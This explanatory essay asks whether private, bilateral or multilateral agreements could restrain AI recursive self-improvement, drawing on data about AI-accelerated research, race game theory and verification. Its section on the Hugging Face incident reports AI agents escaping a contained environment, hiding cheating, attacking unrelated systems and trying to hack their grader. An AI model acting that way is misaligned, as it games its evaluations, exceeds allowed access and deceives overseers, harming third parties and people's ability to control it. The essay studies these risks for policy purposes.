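# Restraint before recursive self-improvement: can private or bilateral deals suffice, or is a multilateral agreement needed?

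## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would restraint before it mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it in the 2000s and 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and company heads, officials and researchers have called for limits before AI systems do that work without people. Much of the debate is about who would have to agree to such limits: the companies alone, the United States and China, or a wider group of states.

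*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Many people use the term for any case of AI helping to build AI, and some of the disagreement over whether RSI "has started" is about which definition to use. It helps to name the stages separately. Under *assistance*, people do the research and an AI system helps with tasks such as drafting a function or finding a bug. Under *directed automation*, AI systems do most of the research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, while people choose the problems and decide which results to trust. Under *full RSI*, models choose the questions, then train and check their successor with little or no human work, and the successor repeats the process.

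Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why the step from directed automation to full RSI matters more than it may seem to. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI makes nine tenths of AI research ten times faster, the whole speeds up a little more than fivefold. Even infinite speed on those nine tenths would give only a tenfold speedup, because people still do the last tenth at their old pace. Anthropic has already seen this effect in its own work, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. Full RSI removes the human bottleneck, and the pace then depends on the supply of computing power (compute) and the discovery of more efficient methods.

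### How far this has gone by late 2026

Anthropic's June account is the most detailed any developer has published. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

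Anthropic's experiments are harder to dismiss. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. In another experiment, a group of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, which is roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale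 models.

The evidence on judgment is thinner. Anthropic selected 129 moments because a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's proposed next step was better than the human's. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, which seems a better guide to whether research could proceed without people. In June, Anthropic judged that full RSI had not arrived and was not inevitable, and that the world was probably heading into something like directed automation.

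Outside the companies, the figure that people quote most is the *time horizon*. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and asked at what task length a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours therefore has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person two hours. (How long the model itself takes is a separate matter.)

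According to Anthropic's summary of METR's measurements, the best Claude model could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The time it took for task length to double had fallen from seven months to about four. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Task length grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

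The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty in the human timings changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that the same proportional increase in human time can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, that makes the recent gains, which are in the range of hours, more impressive than the early ones.

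A more serious worry is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, and those are the tasks on which developers can most easily train their models. METR added some that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed in real work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which is evidence against the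 extrapolated trend as well as the level.

A small METR team studied the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR was confident that growth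 in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came to a different result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, records no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it says some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Yet on November 29 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements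 are largely compatible, because the newspaper uses the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is assistance or directed automation. AI can contribute a lot to parts of that work without speeding up the whole process much, because the remaining parts limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). Anthropic may also be further along, or Google's picture may have changed between October and late November, but public evidence can't settle which explanation is right.

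What seems safe to say is that the leading developers are somewhere in directed automation, at different depths, and that none has reached full RSI. Forecasts of the rest of the way vary. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May. After METR's assessment the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, does allow that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.)

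Even full automation need not lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the two by dividing the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more research effort, and more effort has to produce better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. He still doubts the second, because experiments need compute as well as labour, and a shortage of compute could slow research later even though a twofold speed-up has not yet run into one. He updated strongly towards full automation coming soon, but only moderately towards runaway progress after it.

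### The Hugging Face incident

This reached heads of government so quickly because of an accident. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing open-source AI models. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the agents were trying to cheat on tasks OpenAI had given them and concealed what they were doing. They attacked targets unrelated to those tasks and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He estimated that such a swarm, able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers,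 was perhaps 6 to 12 months away.

Strictly speaking, this was a loss of control and had little to do with self-improvement. It is relevant because in full RSI, AI systems would run the tests that decide whether a new model is fit to build the next one, and agents that tamper with tests would pass their faults on to later models. In June, before the hack, Anthropic had raised the possibility that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and less understood.

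The hack quickly led state attorneys general to open investigations into OpenAI and some members of Congress to demand hearings, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The report also says that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies backed an open letter asking the US government to support pacing. Martin puts the hack first in explaining the change of mood, but also names, among other causes, an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research relevant to bioweapons.

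### What restraint would forbid

Restraint here means any deliberate limit on the approach to RSI, and it covers proposals that have little in common. The mildest, called *pacing*, would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. Martin attributes its appeal to a fatalistic view in the industry that someone will build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and a slight slowdown is the most one can hope for.

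A *waiting period* is the simplest form of pacing. It only bars a developer from using a finished model to help build the next one until a fixed time has passed, and evaluators can examine the model in the meantime. If a developer needs six months per generation, a three-month wait stretches the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If automation shortens the six months to one, the same wait cuts the pace by three quarters, so the rule has a larger effect as the cycle becomes more automated. Its weakness is that it restricts *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own model in-house, where outsiders see little.

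A *cap on training* forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. The limit has the advantage of being a specific number, but it does not restrict better algorithms, so Davidson's doubt about the second link matters in practice. If progress depends on ever larger experiments and training runs, a cap slows the loop a great deal. But the loop continues under the cap if AI researchers can keep improving models without more compute.

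One could instead *ban certain research*, whatever its size, such as letting a model design and train its successor with no person approving the steps. This would directly target what people fear, but the ban's scope is hard to define. Banning any AI contribution to AI research would outlaw the way the leading companies now work, while a developer could get around a ban on only the fully closed cycle by having an employee approve each step without reviewing it. Lorica lists what counts as AI-driven self-improvement among the questions that METR's findings make more pressing for regulators.

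The strictest option short of a permanent stop is a *conditional pause*, in which developers stop all frontier development when an agreed condition is met and resume when it no longer holds. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the *option* to slow or pause, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this position less precisely, reporting that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

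Those terms are hard to specify even for one company. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This disagreement about the threshold arose even though METR had seen extensive non-public data and was on good terms with Anthropic. Between rival states, a disagreement like this would determine whether a pause had begun.

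### Who makes the promise

Any of these limits could be set by several kinds of deal. A *private commitment* is a promise by one or more companies that no state is bound to enforce. Anthropic's undertaking to let outside evaluators work inside the company is an example, and it would still be a private commitment if every competitor copied it. A *bilateral agreement* binds two states, which in this debate nearly always means the United States and China. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between Washington and Moscow, which Anthropic cites as a precedent for verification, was bilateral. A *plurilateral agreement* joins a limited group of states, often those that have the relevant technology, as when nuclear exporters coordinate what they will sell. A *multilateral agreement* is open to all or most states and has common rules, usually with an institution to administer them.

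*International recognition* means that states accept, in a common text, that restraint is required, and treat a breach anywhere as their concern. It is separate from the number of parties to an agreement. States can recognize the need for restraint in a declaration that sets no limits and provides for no inspections, and two governments can bind each other tightly without any other state having accepted that restraint is required.

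The value of adding recognition to a promise is clearest when someone breaks or evades the promise. If a company drops a private commitment, its rivals may drop theirs, and no government has to act. If one party cheats on a bilateral treaty, the other can retaliate, but a third country that an accident would harm has no agreed grounds for complaint. If a developer moves the restricted work to a country outside the deal (*leakage*), the host government has broken no promise. If that government had signed a text saying that restraint is required, other states could at least hold it to that statement, though without inspectors the declaration would not reveal that the work had moved.

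## Why does nobody slow down alone, and what must a deal do to hold?

The heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that they would rather slow down if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of AI companies, describes both companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

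Some of the pressure comes from investors. In mid-September Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their chief executives called for a slowdown. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance doesn't solve a true prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by racing even when certain that the other will hold back. What a deal has to do therefore depends heavily on whether AI developers are really in that position.

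### A race between two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows the difference. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back, they share it equally, and if only one races, the racer takes all of it. If at least one races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and leaves each developer with a loss of 100.

Suppose the other developer holds back. Holding back as well is worth 50. Racing wins 100 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 100 with probability *p*, so it is worth 100 − 200*p* on average. That is more than 50 only if *p* is below 0.25.

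If the other developer races, racing too brings half the prize when nothing goes wrong and is worth 50 − 150*p* on average, while holding back is worth −100*p*. Racing is better at any *p* below 1, because the rival has already created the danger and holding back only gives up a share of the prize.

| Average payoff to one developer | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
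| It races alone | 80 | 20 |
| It holds back, the other races | −10 | −40 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |

At *p* = 0.1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 35, when they could have had 50 if both had held back. At *p* = 0.4 it is an *assurance game* (some writers call it a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game). Each developer would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it fears the other won't.

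With these payoffs, holding back is a developer's better bet if the chance that the other holds back is at least (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). This threshold is 78% at *p* = 0.3 and 50% at *p* = 0.4, so the more dangerous the race looks, the less trust a developer needs before it will hold back.

The claim that nobody slows down alone depends on the game's assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer instead brings its own independent probability *p* of catastrophe, joining a race makes catastrophe more likely, and above *p* = 1/3 a developer does better by holding back even while its rival races. A company that thinks its own systems could cause the catastrophe therefore has a stronger reason for restraint than one that thinks the danger is the same whoever races.

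### When the parties disagree about the risk

The right deal depends on whether the parties are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, they mainly need evidence that the others are holding back, so a good inspection system could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence can backfire, because a developer that is certain its rival has stopped also knows it could take the whole prize by continuing. The deal then has to change the payoffs by penalising racing or rewarding restraint.

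Suppose one developer puts *p* at 0.1 and the other puts it at 0.4. The less worried one races whatever happens. The more worried one would hold back alongside a partner it trusted, but it expects this partner to race, so it races too. An agreement between them needs penalties that are large enough for the less worried party, although the other would have settled for inspections. (Persuasion could also work. Evidence that moved the lower estimate above 0.25 would do the job of a penalty.)

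People disagree about the risk, including those who would have to sign a deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible".

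With the payoffs in the table, a 10% risk of catastrophe produces a prisoner's dilemma. But the 25% threshold comes from invented numbers, and it depends heavily on the size of the loss. If each party would lose 900 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the threshold drops to 5%, and the same 10% risk produces an assurance game. How bad a party thinks the catastrophe would be therefore matters as much as how likely it thinks it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this argument in general form, in response to a commentator who claimed that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

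*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research institute RAND, reaches the same division with a more general model. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country on the baseline path has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when a country's expected gain from accelerating against a rival that doesn't, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than *c*, and a coordination game when it is smaller.

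In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a government with good reason to race must already be in an assurance game. The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would overwhelm the militaries of great powers. If so, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it, and a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The argument is good on how bad the outcome could be but weaker on how likely it is, since Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability of losing control. A government that thinks the danger is terrible but very remote can still want to race.

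Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He argued that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work.) In his view, the discovery that makes AI look more dangerous also makes winning the race look more valuable, and breaking out of an agreement is so easy and tempting that no treaty would be stable.

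That reply depends on the prize being as large as Aschenbrenner believes, which is also in dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that writers on the race seldom say which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, or how a better model would lead to military domination without the necessary factories, energy and supply chains. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival states will probably disagree about who is ahead. They also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. A smaller prize makes the race more like an assurance game, as a larger catastrophe does.

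### What more rivals and more knowledge do to a race

The small game has two identical players who either race or don't. The best-known formal model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), has *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

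Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2, meaning capability can affect the score up to twice as much as safety does.

| Chance of disaster | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
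|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race here becomes more dangerous with more teams and safer with less enmity between them. But when skill counts for much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has much more to gain from dropping its precautions than one that doesn't know its position.

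This would be a problem for any agreement that relies on openness, but later work qualified the result. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, and the more a small lead improves them, the more *decisive* the race is. Learning about a rival can then make the race safer or more dangerous, because states relax when they find they are far apart but cut corners when they find they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive.

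Full RSI might well be a decisive race if a small early lead compounds. In that case, evidence from inspectors that a rival has stopped training would help keep both sides in the deal, but detailed evidence of how capable the rival's models are could make the race worse if the deal later collapsed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build more than 1,000 by 1965. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles, while it had 40. In the Sputnik case, by contrast, accurate information spurred the race. The launch publicly revealed that the race was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it, but the missile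 case does show how expensive a mistaken belief about a rival can be.

A player who is behind may race even when the leader pauses. In a two-state model with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, Roussel and colleagues found a region they call "subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard takes advantage of the pause to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in human players. Participants responded to their opponent's previous choices and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

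*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a laboratory race of this sort. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves carry a growing chance of a setback for that player alone. We can therefore learn something from a game like this about the temptation to catch up, but little about a catastrophe that hits everyone.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, found that a pact between a leader and a laggard can sometimes enforce itself if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

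A leader also has some room to slow down alone. Bauschard quotes Amodei's position that companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. The economist Gan (2026) estimates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the room may be larger than the lead suggests. In his calibration, the follower is six months behind and gets about 80% of its progress from learning what the leader has already discovered. It has less left to learn this way as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

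In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. The results are close partly because Gan assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both programmes. All these figures come from scenario inputs, not data on real countries. Even so, they suggest that the leader can reduce the risk considerably by slowing alone for a limited time, after which it needs a partner.

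### Slow detection and low trust

In the models above, each player chooses once, but in practice developers decide repeatedly as the technology advances. Repetition normally helps cooperation, because a player that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once and ends the game. In the simplest repeated version of their model, where each country sticks to one path, restraint survives a temptation to race only if going slowly brings greater benefits in the meantime. When the chance of AGI arriving in any round rises from 10% to 50%, the advantage needed to offset a given temptation becomes nine times as large. Threats of future retaliation are also weakest when AGI is near, which is when a deal on RSI would have to work.

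Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's level sets the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, so firms that stop can keep earning from what they already have. When the risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

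If both firms see each other's decisions at once, they stop at a predictable point. If news of a stop travels slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped alone would lose too much ground before its rival noticed and followed. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is the type that never stops, even when both are in fact willing to stop.

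Faster detection does not always help, however. At moderate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to hold off until it has proof that the other has stopped, so that both stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. If detection becomes fast enough, that equilibrium returns. This suggests that a deal should set a common date for restraint, so that nobody has to go first. The model assumes that stopping is permanent, which no realistic pause would be, and a party's ability to restart creates a further problem.

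### When does cheating fail to pay?

Once a deal exists, each party has to find compliance more attractive than secret cheating. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *S* the penalty if others catch it, and *d* the probability that they do. Suppose too that a cheater who is caught loses the gain. Cheating then brings *G* with probability 1 − *d* and costs *S* with probability *d*, so it fails to pay when

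*dS* ≥ (1 − *d*)*G*, or equivalently *d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *S*).

With a gain of 10 from cheating and a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must reach two thirds to deter it. If the penalty rises to 30, a chance of one in four is enough. If the gain rises to 100 while the penalty stays at 5, even a 95% chance of detection falls slightly short. An agreement can therefore hold with imperfect inspections if the penalty is heavy, but no realistic inspection system can make up for a trivial penalty when the gain is huge.

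The penalty can be something other than a fine or a sanction. In the multi-team race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that gets caught can't use its products and earns nothing that round. Between states, the obvious penalty is that the deal ends and the other side starts racing again.

Gan works out a case of this kind in which cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. The gain from cheating is then 0.7 and the penalty is the 1.5 that a cheater loses when cooperation collapses, so the condition above gives a surprisingly low required detection probability of 32%. Gan cautions that at that level a rational government is just indifferent between cheating and complying, and one that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A country that fears a reckless or mistaken rival will want a much better chance of detection than deterrence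 alone requires.

A country may also be unwilling to punish cheating by restarting the race, since that would hurt it as well as the cheater. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe from a full race, the leader prefers to go on waiting even after it has caught the follower cheating. No amount of monitoring then deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety work have made a race more survivable. So the belief that racing is extremely dangerous makes countries want a deal, but it also weakens the threat of racing as a way to enforce one. A deal between countries that fear a race this much probably needs some other penalty, one that does less harm to those imposing it.

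### Detection has to beat the breakout

The parties to an agreement must be able to detect a breach and respond before the cheater gains an advantage they cannot undo. The time the cheater needs to gain that advantage is called *breakout time*, an idea from nuclear arms control. As Gan notes, a US government assessment of verification under START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, separated three steps: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Each step uses up part of the breakout time.

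METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length gives a rough idea of how much a breach could gain. If a secret programme kept up that rate while everyone else stood still, a year's undetected breach would increase its task length about tenfold, and a 90-day breach about 1.8-fold. Task length is a poor measure of strategic advantage, and a hidden programme would probably have less compute than the open ones behind METR's trend, so these figures are more likely too high than too low. But a breach that automated AI research might speed up the doubling.

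Delay in detecting a breach also makes deterrence harder. Suppose the gain *G* is the increase over the starting level, which is 0.8 after 90 days and 9 after a year, and the penalty is fixed at 5 on the same scale. Deterring cheating then requires a 14% chance of detection for the 90-day breach and 64% for the year-long one. Frequent inspections can therefore deter cheating even if each one is more likely to miss a breach.

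Breakout time can shrink even if everyone complies. In Gan's model, both sides freeze their capabilities but keep installing compute, so the later a programme starts to cheat, the faster it advances. The time the follower needs to catch the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A standard requiring detection within a year would be adequate on the first day, but if a breach began at month 12 and inspectors found it ten months later, it would already have succeeded.

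Monitoring has to intensify as the window closes, and after about 19 months in Gan's example it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start. These figures depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration, but the argument that monitoring must intensify is convincing for any pause that lets compute keep growing.

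Closely matched countries have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Gan also finds that the deal lasts longer, until about month 25, if it commits both sides to the same verified safety research, because this makes cooperation safer and hence more valuable.

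### Are states and companies players at all?

All of this treats "the United States" or "OpenAI" as a single player with one set of payoffs, and critics can fairly say that no such player exists. Abraham and colleagues themselves acknowledge several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, who were asking for tools to slow a process they help to run. A president may want a treaty that an intelligence agency plans to evade, and a company's investors may want speed when its safety staff want a pause. If so, no single value of *p* or *G* can represent the whole state or company in the formulas.

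The reply is that the models assume only that someone has the power to hold back, and that incentives push whoever holds that power in roughly the same direction. The employees' letter is some evidence for this, since people who disagreed with the pace still described a pressure that no single company could resist. In the human experiment, unsafe choices varied with the rival's behaviour and the player's position, not only with risk preferences.

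Still, the objection affects the compliance condition, because the people who gain from a breach may not be the ones who are penalized. If a research director would get the credit for a breakthrough while the state would bear the penalty for breaking the treaty, then *S* may be close to zero for the person who decides. Internal division can also help a deal, because employees who dislike a secret project may report it, which raises *d*. An agreement between governments therefore has to apply to the people who can start a training run, and it should also protect those who might report a secret one.

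### Five tests for a deal

The first requirement is *coverage*, because in these models anyone who races creates danger. A deal must bind every party that could cause the catastrophe, or at least slow outsiders enough that members don't feel forced to race. It must also cover the dangerous activity itself, including work on AI models that a developer uses only in-house.

*Verifiability* means that others can detect a breach with high enough probability, from evidence the suspect doesn't control, and early enough to respond. The probability needed depends on the gain from a breach and the penalty for it, so no single detection rate will suit every agreement.

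*Consequences for breach* must outweigh the temptation for the people who would do the cheating, and the other parties must be willing to impose them. Those parties are unlikely to carry out a threat to resume a race that everyone considers suicidal.

*Durability* is the hardest to judge in advance. The deal has to survive growing stocks of compute, better algorithms, changes in who is ahead, and the approach of a point after which retaliation no longer matters. A fixed limit and inspection schedule will tend to weaken even if nobody cheats, so the parties need an agreed way to tighten the terms.

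*Legitimacy* doesn't follow from the racers' incentives. A catastrophe would also hit countries and citizens who had no share in the gains and no say in taking the risk, though most of these models treat the racers as the only people affected. An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", as Roussel and colleagues recount. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The public and outside governments are more likely to help enforce a deal they regard as fair, whereas a deal that looks like a cartel of the leaders gives everyone else a reason to work around it.

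## Can commitments between companies hold?

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and their executives can change a training plan within days. Their researchers also know better than any ministry which parts of AI research are closest to running without people. A treaty takes longer, and in the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Seven months would be quick for negotiating an arms treaty, but at METR's latest doubling time, the length of task AI can handle would roughly quadruple in that period.

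Governments also lack much of what they would need to run their own system. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for governing frontier AI covered preemption (federal law overriding state law) in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors on which everything else depended. Most of these did not exist yet. The institute was criticizing a developer's plan, but its finding also supports the case for private action, because hardly anyone outside the companies can measure much until these methods, definitions and assessors are in place.

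David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has another reason to prefer private action. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he thinks a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. In his view, models would wait for approval, and the United States would handicap itself against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. A voluntary slowdown would have the same effect on competition with China while it lasted, but companies could drop it as soon as it began to hurt them. Sacks presumably sees that as an advantage, but it is the main problem for anyone who wants the restraint to last.

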